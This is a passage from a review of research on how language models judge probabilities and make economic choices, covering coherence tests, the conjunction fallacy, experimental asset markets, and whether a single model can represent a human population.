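Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgement. It assumes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but can consult it only by drawing N samples, such as remembered or imagined days. The person then combines the samples with a prior of strength β that favours the middle of the scale. The average judgement is

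(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, underlying probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 become average judgements of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.667. If these are the probabilities of A, "B and not A", and "A or B", the underlying values satisfy the equation, since 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.7 = 0, but the average judgements give 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.667 = 0.083. This is because each judgement includes the same extra amount, β/(N + 2β), which is added twice and subtracted only once. The variance of the judgements is Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)², which is largest at θ = 0.5.

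The evidence for this explanation is weak. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same patterns, and Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers don't show which theory is right. They prefer the Bayesian Sampler because other researchers have described next-word prediction as implicit Bayesian inference, but that analogy doesn't test the explanation. Anything that pulls answers towards the middle would also produce the first pattern, and answers near the ends of a scale have less room to vary.

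Some of the incoherence may arise when a model turns what it has learned into a written number. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) extracted coherent probabilities from models' internal representations. Coherence is expected because the method imposes the rules of probability, but the paper suggests, based on its results, that models lose useful information when they write their estimates as text.

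### A statement and its opposite

The simplest test is whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran this test on Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning turned off. For each of 160 texts, they asked whether each of three labels applied and, separately, whether it did not. They did not run the test on people.

When the researchers used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as its first word, the sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and the model favoured "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122. A model's coherence, like its default choices, therefore depends partly on how researchers ask. Newer or larger models may also do better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's pairs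 summed to almost exactly 1.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chances of success and of failure in 60 everyday situations, such as passing an exam. The two chances should add up to 100%, but the average total ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, and was 110% for GPT-5.4. The error disappeared in every model when the prompt stated the probability.

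Cho and Koshiyama's score adds a model's answers for the chance of success and the chance of failure, then subtracts 100. They describe a total above 100 as optimism, but a model that answers 60 for success and 50 for failure gets the same score as one that answers 50 and 60. The totals are good evidence of incoherence, but they don't show which outcome the model favours. The study also has no human comparison.

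One study that does have a human benchmark, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), finds models more coherent than people. It compares the percentages that models and people assign to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". For each pair of opposites, the models' average percentages came closer to adding up to 100 than people's did. But the task is about what words mean, and a model can use these words consistently while giving incoherent probability estimates for real events.

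### Seven frontier models and a hidden cause

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the most detailed test of recent models, using the law of total probability. It compares the models with the rules of probability and with correct answers, but not with people.

In one item, sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt gives the sources' track records. The hidden fact Z is whether one newspaper, the Gazette, is careful. The correct probability of that is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

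0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate call, so the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. The gap between the model's direct answer and the one calculated from its component probabilities measures incoherence. Other items were about faulty machines, battery tests and claims with several linked parts. Some items stated every probability, while others used words such as "usually".

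The gaps are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate gaps that appeared only with some wordings from gaps that persisted. The two gap columns below use different kinds of average, so figures are comparable only within a column. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer | Correlation of gap with error |
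|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 | 0.40 |

The least coherent model's average gap was about 4.5 times as large as the most coherent model's. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both had average gaps of less than two percentage points, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

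Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but Gemini's gaps persisted on particular items, while GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several of GLM's answers would reduce them. The estimates of the persistent gaps are less certain than the averages because they rest on only 83 cases. For Grok, GLM and Opus, the data can't rule out a persistent gap of zero.

In most models, persistent incoherence occurred on particular items and did not shift all answers in one direction. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. Applying the same correction to every answer could not fix such errors. The gaps were tiny when an item was a plain calculation and largest when it described linked claims in words. On those items, Haiku's average gap was 0.80 and Gemini's was 0.64.

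DeepSeek made one of its few errors in a plain calculation on a problem about batteries. A table showed how many of 300 batteries from two production lines kept their capacity after slow or fast charging. DeepSeek had to find the probability that a randomly chosen battery would keep its capacity if it were charged slowly. The older line made 54% of the batteries, and 79% of its slow-charged ones kept their capacity, compared with 39% for the newer line. The correct answer is 0.54 × 0.79 + 0.46 × 0.39, or about 0.605. DeepSeek gave each part of this calculation correctly but answered 0.6735, which is the share that kept their capacity among the batteries that had been charged slowly. Most of those came from the older line, which performed better.

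Longer reasoning did not go with greater coherence. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but they also differ from the rest in many other ways. Comparing three wordings of the same question within each model gives better evidence, and the wordings that led to more reasoning did not get more coherent answers (correlations between −0.08 and 0.13). Other experiments found large gains from turning reasoning on. These results are consistent with that, because all seven models reasoned here, but they suggest that more reasoning adds little after a certain point.

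Incoherent answers were also less accurate in every model. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer's error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this link is unavoidable, since two answers that disagree can't both be right. A large gap is still a useful warning when nobody knows the correct answer, but it doesn't show which answer to trust. On items with large gaps, Gemini's direct answers were usually less accurate than the ones built from the parts, but Haiku's and DeepSeek's were usually more accurate.

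### From a probability to a decision

A model can also state one probability and act as if it believed another. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loss from a bad decision into two parts. Belief loss comes from acting on the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The optimisation residual is the amount added to or subtracted from that loss when the model's action differs from the one its stated probability implies.

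Suppose the loss is 70 for a false alarm and 30 for a missed problem, so raising the alarm is worthwhile if the probability of a problem is above 70%. The correct probability is 75%. The model's stated probability is 65%, but it raises the alarm anyway. Following its stated belief and staying silent would have increased the expected loss from 17.5 to 22.5, so the belief loss is 5. The residual is −5 because the model avoided that loss by making the right decision, contrary to its stated belief.

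Sun and colleagues gave models records of past cases and asked separately for a probability and for decisions under nine different costs. They had no human sample. In the simplest problems, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors that caused a loss when they reasoned. As the cases gained more features, any losses came mainly from the models' beliefs. Some of that loss may be unfair to count against the models, because the prompt did not say how the features were related to the outcome. When the researchers scored the same answers under another plausible rule, the belief loss fell.

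Even when the prompt gave it the probability, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the action that followed from it only 87% to 90% of the time. With medium reasoning, it did so reliably.

Models trained only to state accurate probabilities did not necessarily make better decisions. Training models only on decisions improved their decisions but not the accuracy of their stated probabilities, so a model's good decisions are weak evidence that its stated probabilities are accurate.

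### The surgeon and the person who judges like Bayes

In 2019 Cao and colleagues asked people for a set of related probabilities about gender and occupation, then asked what they thought of someone who reasoned in the same way. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* repeats the experiments with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now replaced, and reanalyses the original human data. The models can therefore be compared directly with people on nearly identical questions.

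The first experiment concerns two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman, one of whom is a doctor and the other a nurse. The 294 people and the models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that either the man or the woman had recently performed surgery. They also estimated what percentages of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

People's answers allowed for some nurses performing surgery. In 99% to 100% of trials, the models answered that 0% of nurses do, which implies a posterior of 100% that the person is a doctor. When Claude gave the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery before the posterior, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it gave them last, its median posterior was 95%. That would be right for a man with a prior of 67%, which is close to Claude's median, if doctors were about ten times as likely as nurses to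 perform surgery, but Claude then answered that no nurses do. The order of the questions also affected people, but less.

These errors were small, as were people's. An answer of 0% is also a defensible description of what nurses do. The models' answers were more rigid than people's, but not clearly less accurate.

The second part concerns a man and a woman who have both performed surgery. "Person X" says that the man is more likely to be a doctor. When asked for their own view, 93% of people said the two were equally likely, as did both models in every trial. In the main experiment, 348 people and the models first made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated Person X's statement from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1.

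People also objected less when Person X made the same kind of statement about butchers, firefighters and construction workers, while the models stayed strongly negative. With imaginary money to give away, Claude gave Person X nothing and gave 15 cents to someone who had called the man and woman equally likely. GPT-4o gave both about the same amount.

The models' own likelihoods weaken the paper's charge of hypocrisy. If nurses never perform surgery, the man and the woman are equally certain to be doctors, so Person X is wrong. Person X is right only if some nurses perform surgery, because then the larger share of men among doctors matters. The human participants' beliefs were closer to this, so the charge fits them better. Even if Person X is wrong about probability, that doesn't explain why Claude gave the minimum scores for fairness and justness.

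### The conjunction fallacy beyond Linda

The best-known violation of the rules of probability is the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's famous problem, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), 85% of their participants thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Some later experiments found fewer errors when participants could earn money, but another found that money and feedback didn't help unless the problem was also simpler.

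At least some chat models avoid this mistake on the original problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, correctly answered all ten of the belief questions that Bini and colleagues asked, including this one. Because the problem is so famous, researchers have also tried changing it. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) set out to test whether calling Linda "Bob" in a worked example changes a model's answers. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) added to the description that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in that movement. Although the description now states the answer, the paper uses the reasoning model o1's response as an example of faulty reasoning.

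In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a specialised model that returns quick choices and probabilities instead of written text. Its results show the sharpest contrast between old and new versions. Jev was right in all 500 responses to an original version of the problem and wrong in all 500 to an adapted one, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across 30 further scenarios, it was wrong 54% of the time. It was always wrong on nine of them and always right on eleven, and on two others the order of the options could change its accuracy from 0% to 100%.

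Jev's results don't carry over to chat models. On 50 conjunction items, Cho and Koshiyama found violations in only 0% to 10% of cases for five chat models, including Gemini Flash 3 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests also differed in format, since Jev chose between two statements and the chat models gave probabilities. Some chat models may still overrate conjunctions by smaller amounts. On Potash's linked claims, where the whole claim is true only if every part is, Haiku's direct estimates were often higher than its other answers implied, while Gemini's were often lower.

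No people answered the new items in any of these tests. The 85% figure comes from the Linda problem and can't serve as a human benchmark for other scenarios, where people might make far fewer mistakes. At least one chat model does better on Linda than most of the original participants did, but these tests don't show how chat models compare with people on conjunctions in general.

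## Why a default model is not a representative agent

Some researchers and companies use a language model in place of people, for example to estimate how investors would react to a new fund. This assumes that one model's typical answer can represent the answers of a whole population. Economists have long argued about whether any single decision maker can represent a population.

### The representative agent in economics

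An economy contains millions of consumers with different tastes and incomes. Many economic models replace them with a representative agent, one imaginary consumer whose choices equal the sum of everyone's choices. Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, traces the idea to Alfred Marshall, who used a "representative firm" to describe the supply of an industry whose firms differed.

*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) makes the classic objection that even if every individual maximises utility, the group need not behave like any utility-maximising individual.

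This can happen with two shoppers who each have 100 points to spend in each of two rounds. As in the earlier example of inconsistent choices, a unit of A costs half a point and a unit of B costs one point in round 1, and the prices swap in round 2. In each round, the first shopper buys 100 units of B first and spends any points left on A. The second buys 100 units of A first and spends any points left on B.

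| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First shopper | No A, 100 B | 50 A, 100 B |
| Second shopper | 100 A, 50 B | 100 A, no B |
| Both together | 100 A, 150 B | 150 A, 100 B |

Each shopper's choices are consistent, because the first could not have afforded her round 2 bundle in round 1, when it would have cost 125 points, and the second could not have afforded his round 1 bundle in round 2. But their combined purchases are inconsistent. They spent 200 points together in each round, when the other round's combined bundle would have cost only 175. A single shopper who made these purchases would have to prefer each combined bundle to the other.

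Kirman's other objections apply even when a representative agent matches the group. It may stop matching once conditions change, especially if the change affects some people more than others. He cites an analysis of margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares. These rules affect only some investors, so a representative built before the rules change gives misleading predictions about the effects. The representative can also prefer one situation to another when every person it represents has the opposite preference. And if its predictions fail, researchers can't tell whether they were wrong about how people behave or wrong to replace many people with one.

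Later work found that the conditions for a good representative agent are very strict. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, found that an agent can inherit the structure of a population's preferences only if people's utility is linear in what they receive and any parameter on which they differ, such as risk aversion, enters as a separate added term. An, Chang and Kim (2008), in *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, simulated an economy of varied households and found that a single household could explain its totals only with a utility function that was unstable or had the wrong shape.

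Economists choose a representative agent's preferences so that its choices match the group's combined choices. Developers don't normally fit a chat model's preferences to the measured choices of any population, so experiments are needed to find out how closely the model's choices match a population's.

### A gamble that half the population accepts

A model can stand in for a population only if it matches people's average choice, the spread of their choices and how both change with conditions. Matching the average is not enough, as a gamble with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 shows.

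If value is proportional to money, someone accepts this gamble when their loss aversion, λ, is below 150/100 = 1.5. Suppose half the population has a λ of 1.2 and accepts, while the other half has a λ of 3.3 and refuses. Their mean λ is 2.25, which happens to equal Tversky and Kahneman's median for students. The table shows how often different choosers accept as the possible gain changes and the possible loss stays at 100.

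| Possible gain | Population | Model with λ = 1.1 | Agent with the mean λ of 2.25 | Agent with λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 150 | 50% | 100% | 0% | Indifferent |
| 250 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 350 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models tested in 2026 typically have a λ of 1.1. A model with that λ accepts every gamble in the table, so it overestimates demand for the first three. An agent with the population's mean λ also fails to represent the population. It refuses the gamble that half the people accept, and it switches from refusing to accepting when the gain rises from 150 to 250, although nobody in the population does.

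The agent with a λ of 1.5 can match the population's share at a gain of 150 by tossing a coin, but it also gets the response to a larger gain wrong. Even at 150, it matches only the share. If you offer the gamble twice, the agent gives different answers half the time, while nobody in the population does.

### Markets of model traders

Experimental asset markets test whether models reproduce the price that emerges when many traders interact. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a design in which people often create bubbles, where the price rises far above what the asset is worth. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash and trades for 30 periods. In each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, each share is worth 14 units.

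That is also the share's fundamental value throughout. At a price of 14, the average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on 14 units of cash, so a trader who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer the share to cash, or cash to the share. Paying much more than that makes sense only if you expect to sell the share to someone else at an even higher price.

The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. All six models have since been replaced. The researchers compared these markets with 19 human markets, whose participants included Caltech students and staff and people recruited online. The table gives the average squared distance of the price from 14, the square root of that average as a typical distance, and the correlation over time between each model's prices and the average human price.

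| Traders | Average squared distance | Typical distance | Correlation with human prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 | −0.40 |
| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 | −0.11 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| People (average price) | 429.80 | 20.7 | – |

Even GPT-3.5, the least accurate model, kept prices about four times as close to 14 as people did. The true difference is probably larger, because averaging the human prices across markets smooths out bubbles that peak at different times. The correlations show that a model can misjudge the size of a bubble but get its timing roughly right, as Grok-2 did. Gemini instead priced the shares well below 14 and then corrected upwards, which no human market did to the same extent.

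Each model was prompted to maximise its own profit, so these prices don't strictly show default behaviour. Henning and colleagues also found that the models' trading strategies varied less than people's.

Newer models do not all price assets this calmly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where traders only forecast prices. The researchers copied the design from a 2008 experiment with people. Six forecasters predict the next price in each of 50 periods, earn more for accurate predictions and never see one another's forecasts. The current price is

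price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 60, because if everyone forecasts 60 the price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60. But if everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts nearly come true, so following a rising trend pays as long as the others do the same.

The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. The last two columns cover only markets with bubbles.

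| Six forecasters of this type | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall to half the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

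Qwen3-32B's average overpricing was closest to people's, but it formed bubbles only about half as often. Qwen3-14B's bubble frequency was closer to people's, though its bubbles grew more than twice as fast and took much longer to burst. The human figures are rough because they come from only six markets, but these differences are large.

Reasoning did not reliably move prices towards the fundamental value. The reasoning model o3-mini produced the largest average overpricing of all 15 models, and Qwen3-14B formed bubbles only with its reasoning turned on. Being able to extrapolate a trend is apparently enough to inflate a bubble. The models that kept prices near 60 also worked out what the asset was worth.

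For every model but Qwen3-32B, markets made up of copies of that model either always formed a bubble or never did. This was true even though the copies made somewhat different forecasts, except those of Gemini 3 Flash. Saxena and colleagues then ran 50 markets with one forecaster from each of six different models. Bubbles appeared in 52% of these markets, sometimes after a long calm period, although only two of the six models form bubbles in markets of their own copies.

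A model's behaviour also depended on which other models were in the market. When GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend after this earned little. Gemini did so by predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Adding Gemini made price swings larger, while adding GPT-5 Mini made them smaller. The all-Gemini markets, where the price stayed at 60, gave no sign of this. The result illustrates Kirman's warning that a group's behaviour depends on how its members interact.

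### Spread and response in the 11–20 game

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) compares whole distributions of answers in a much simpler game. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20 shekels.

If you expect the other player to ask for 20, your best request is 19, which earns 39 in total. If you expect 19, you should ask for 18, and so on. You can therefore estimate from a request how many steps ahead a player has thought. Most steps cost a shekel of guaranteed money, so the best choice depends on what other people do.

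The researchers compared the models with 108 people whose answers came from the 2012 paper that introduced the game. Between February and April 2024, they put the question to eight models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, in 1,000 separate sessions each. The typical person asked for 17, while most of the advanced models asked for 19 or 20. Every model's distribution differed significantly from the human one, including that of GPT-3.5, whose requests covered the whole range and varied more than people's did. Adding variety therefore does not by itself make a distribution more human.

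These models had done better in a famous game that tests the same kind of thinking, where other researchers found that they reasoned at least as deeply as people. Gao and colleagues asked the models to reproduce the instructions of both games. The models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time for the famous game and almost never for the 11–20 game, so some of their earlier success may have come from memory.

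Two variants of the game test how choices change with the rules. In the first, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then chose 19 more often, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. In the second, every request below 20 costs the same fixed amount, which removes most of the risk from asking for less. People's answers hardly changed, but those of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet changed a lot. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resembled people here only because their answers did not change in either variant.

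A model can also match people under one set of conditions and then overreact to a change. *Superficial Alignment, Subtle Divergence, and Nudge Sensitivity in LLM Decision-Making* had models choose between options with several features. The models' choices resembled people's on the surface, but marking one option as the default influenced the models much more than people. A company that used such a model to test a preselected pension plan would overestimate how many people would keep it.

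### More calls, higher temperature and demographic labels

Researchers have tried several easy ways to simulate a population with one model. The simplest is to ask the same question more times, but this only measures that model's answers more precisely. Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions per model, which is a fair test of this method, and the extra answers only made it more certain that the models differed from people.

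On some questions, asking a model repeatedly produces almost no range of answers. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* describes work by Park and colleagues in which a model answered certain questions about economic preferences, judgement and moral philosophy with little or no variation. They call this the "correct answer" effect.

Raising the temperature adds variation by pushing every answer towards an even split, much as lower decisiveness does. Suppose a model replies with a single word and, at a temperature of 1, accepts a gamble 99% of the time. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 2 the odds fall from 99:1 to about 10:1, and the model accepts 91% of the time. A higher temperature might reproduce the 50% of people who accept the 150/100 gamble, but it would also make the model sometimes accept terrible gambles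 that everyone refuses. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 left the results about the same.

Gao and colleagues found that adding demographic details to prompts made models' answers in the 11–20 game neither more varied nor more human-like, even though people's preferences vary with age, income and education. They recruited 143 Americans to play the game, recorded eight facts about each, including age, income, education and religion, and put these descriptions in the models' prompts.

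Labels sometimes do change answers. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate a shop's decision to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a storm, from "very unfair" to "completely fair". They gave the model six political identities, from socialist to libertarian, and four price increases, and ran each combination 100 times at a temperature of 1. The socialists objected more than the libertarians, but there was very little disagreement within each group, and in about half of the 24 combinations all 100 answers were identical.

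People within real groups differ a great deal. If the proportions of people with a λ of 1.2 and a λ of 3.3 are the same among men and women, young and old, then a demographic label doesn't help predict which type someone is. Even a model that responded perfectly to the label would give every group the same average and miss the split within each one.

Using several different models also adds variety and can make outcomes much less uniform. When Henning and colleagues mixed four copies of each of their six models, prices stayed near the fundamental value in two of three markets, and the third produced a bubble with a lower peak than bubbles in human markets usually have. But the proportions of the models in a simulation are unrelated to the proportions of different kinds of people in a population.

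### Within the human range

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion about how closely chatbots resemble people. They had ChatGPT versions based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 play six well-known games about trust, fairness, cooperation and risk, 30 times in each role. The human benchmark was unusually large, with 88,595 players from a classroom platform, mostly college and high-school students.

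The researchers repeatedly drew one choice by a chatbot and one by a person, and the choice that was more common among people won. They used data for this comparison instead of human judges, who tend to overestimate how rational other people are. On average, the GPT-4 version won or tied more often than a randomly chosen person did, while the older version did worse than people. Most of both chatbots' choices also fell within the range of human choices.

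This is good evidence that the chatbots did not behave bizarrely, but the test favours a player that always makes the same choice. Suppose 60% of people choose X and 40% choose Y. A chatbot that always chooses X wins 40% of the comparisons, ties the rest and never loses. A randomly drawn person wins 24%, loses 24% and ties 52%. The chatbot scores better than a real person even though it never makes the choice that 40% of people make. Mei and colleagues point this out, and add that a judge who knew the chatbot's habits could identify it by its lack of variety.

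In their risk game, for example, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open and earns money for each one, but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Opening k boxes earns an average of k × (100 − k)/100 times the reward for one box, which is highest when k is 50. Both chatbots mostly opened 50. That was also the most common human choice, so it scores well on the test. But people's choices varied widely, and a distinct group opened only one box. A firm that planned for all its customers to open 50 would have nothing to offer that group.

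In another game, an investor decides how much money to pass to a second player. The amount triples, and the second player chooses how much to return. GPT-4 generally invested about half of its money, while people tended towards one extreme or the other. Like the agent with the mean λ, GPT-4 made a choice that fell between those of two groups of people and was typical of neither.

The averages differed too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by betraying the other. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 92% of sessions, compared with 45% of people. When dividing money with a stranger, many people kept everything, but the chatbots never did. A simulation built on either chatbot would therefore predict too much generosity, even though some people make each of the choices the chatbot made.

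Mei and colleagues, too, compare the chatbots' narrow spread to that of one person answering many times. According to a University of Michigan article about the study, that narrowness matters in product design, policymaking and education.

### Simulated agents as cheap pilots

Horton and colleagues defend a more modest use of language models. They propose learning from a model, which they call *Homo silicus*, in the way economists already learn from working out what the imaginary *Homo economicus* would do in different situations. Their simulated experiments took minutes and cost very little, so a researcher could try many wordings and conditions before paying real participants. They say the results still need to be confirmed with people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls a similar approach "simulate-then-validate", in which simulations help researchers decide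 which hypotheses to test next.

A pilot can be useful without representing a population, because it can reveal a confusing question, a mistake in the payoffs or an effect worth looking for. Models can also be good at predicting results when researchers ask them to. Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* that found that models such as GPT-4 predict the outcomes of many social science experiments surprisingly well. The outcome is often a difference between two groups' averages, which a model can predict correctly without choosing as people do or reproducing how much they vary.

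Henning and colleagues disagree, and advise against using model markets even to pilot human ones. Their results support this for experiments on bubbles, since a pilot with Claude or GPT-4o would have suggested that there were no bubbles to study.

Horton and colleagues also suggest using models to work out how many participants an experiment needs, but this is risky because a model's answers may vary less than people's. The number needed to detect an effect of a given size grows with the square of the standard deviation of people's answers. If a model's answers have half that standard deviation, the calculation will recommend only a quarter of the participants required. If a model gives the same answer 100 times, its answers can't be used for this calculation at all.

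Horton and colleagues also found that models without personas were poor substitutes for people in games about sharing money. Llama 3 70B's choices seemed fairly selfish, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly chose whatever gave the two players the largest total. In one game, however, 52% of people preferred an equal split to a larger total.

They therefore replaced the default with a mixture of three personas. One cared only about the total payoff, one only about fairness and one only about its own payoff. The researchers chose the proportions that best reproduced people's choices in six simple games. For GPT-4o, these were 37%, 10% and 53%. They then tested the mixtures on new games in which both players make a decision. Across the four models, the average squared error in the predicted shares fell from 0.182 with the defaults to 0.094 with the mixtures. A typical error therefore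 fell from about 43 percentage points to about 31, which is still large.

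## Calibrating a model to human choices

Researchers calibrate a model to human data by changing its prompt or training until its choices match those measured in people. Horton and colleagues' mixture of three personas is an example. (Calibrated confidence is different. It means that stated probabilities match how often events happen.) Calibration methods differ in how much human data they use and in whether anyone has tested the calibrated model on problems that weren't used to adjust it.

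### Six profiles and eight investor biases

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, used only prompts. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced, six short investor profiles. One investor was rational. The other five each had one bias: loss aversion, overconfidence, following the crowd, expecting trends to continue, or judging companies by how closely they resembled past successes. Each model answered as 100 investors per profile in eight experiments, for a total of 19,200 observations. The assets and price histories were invented, so the models could not have read about them.

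The loss-aversion experiment used even chances of gaining some amount or losing $100. The other seven measures were:

- **Herding:** how often an investor follows the crowd against private information.
- **Extrapolation (θ):** the share of the latest month's unusual return that an investor expects to see again next month.
- **Anchoring:** the correlation between an arbitrary starting number and the investor's valuation.
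- **Overconfidence:** how often the investor's 80% ranges contain the true outcome. The right answer is 0.80, and lower figures mean more overconfidence.
- **Disposition ratio:** the share of winning investments sold, divided by the share of losing ones sold. A ratio of 1 means no bias.
- **Probability weighting:** how often an investor picks the asset that resembles a lottery ticket.
- **Representativeness:** the weight on a company's story relative to its finances.

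The table gives the value under the rational profile, the highest value that Yee and Koh report for a biased profile (the lowest for overconfidence), and the human benchmark. The fifth column, calculated from those figures, compares the biased-profile value with the benchmark.

| Bias | Rational profile | Biased profile | Human benchmark | Biased profile against benchmark | Yee and Koh's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
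| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 33% above | Strong |
| Herding | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 29% above | Strong |
| Extrapolation (θ) | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 47% above | Strong |
| Anchoring | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 56% above | Strong |
| Overconfidence | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 54% below | Directional |
| Disposition ratio | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1.60 | 87% below | Weak |
| Probability weighting | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 14% below | Moderate |
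| Representativeness | 0.15 | 1.08 | 1.65 | 35% below | Weak |

Yee and Koh conclude that uncalibrated models are closer to rational standards than people are, so nobody should treat them as representative investors. They also conclude that the right profile can make several biases as strong as people's or stronger.

### What the baseline measures

The baseline in this experiment was a rational profile, which described an analytical investor who decides by expected value and Bayesian updating. There was no condition without a profile, so the experiment did not measure default behaviour. A model that showed little loss aversion under the rational profile may just have followed the instruction.

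Most of the baseline answers are not rational either. Yee and Koh put the herding rate that Bayes' rule implies in such experiments at about 0.30, half the models' rate. The invented monthly returns were independent, so the best forecast is always the long-run average (θ = 0). At a θ of 0.44, an investor who has just seen an 11% return on an asset that averages 1% forecasts 5.4%. People, at 0.60, would forecast 7%, so the models were less biased than people but still far from the rational forecast of 1%.

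The models showed two of the biases more strongly than people did. Their valuations followed the arbitrary anchor more closely (0.61, compared with 0.43 for people), and their 80% confidence ranges contained the outcome 47% of the time, compared with 65% for people.

The disposition ratio of 0.06 means that the models sold losing investments about 17 times as readily as winning ones. Yee and Koh describe this as a near-zero disposition effect, but the neutral ratio is 1. Unless the scenarios gave some good reason to sell losers, 0.06 is an extreme bias in the opposite direction to people's.

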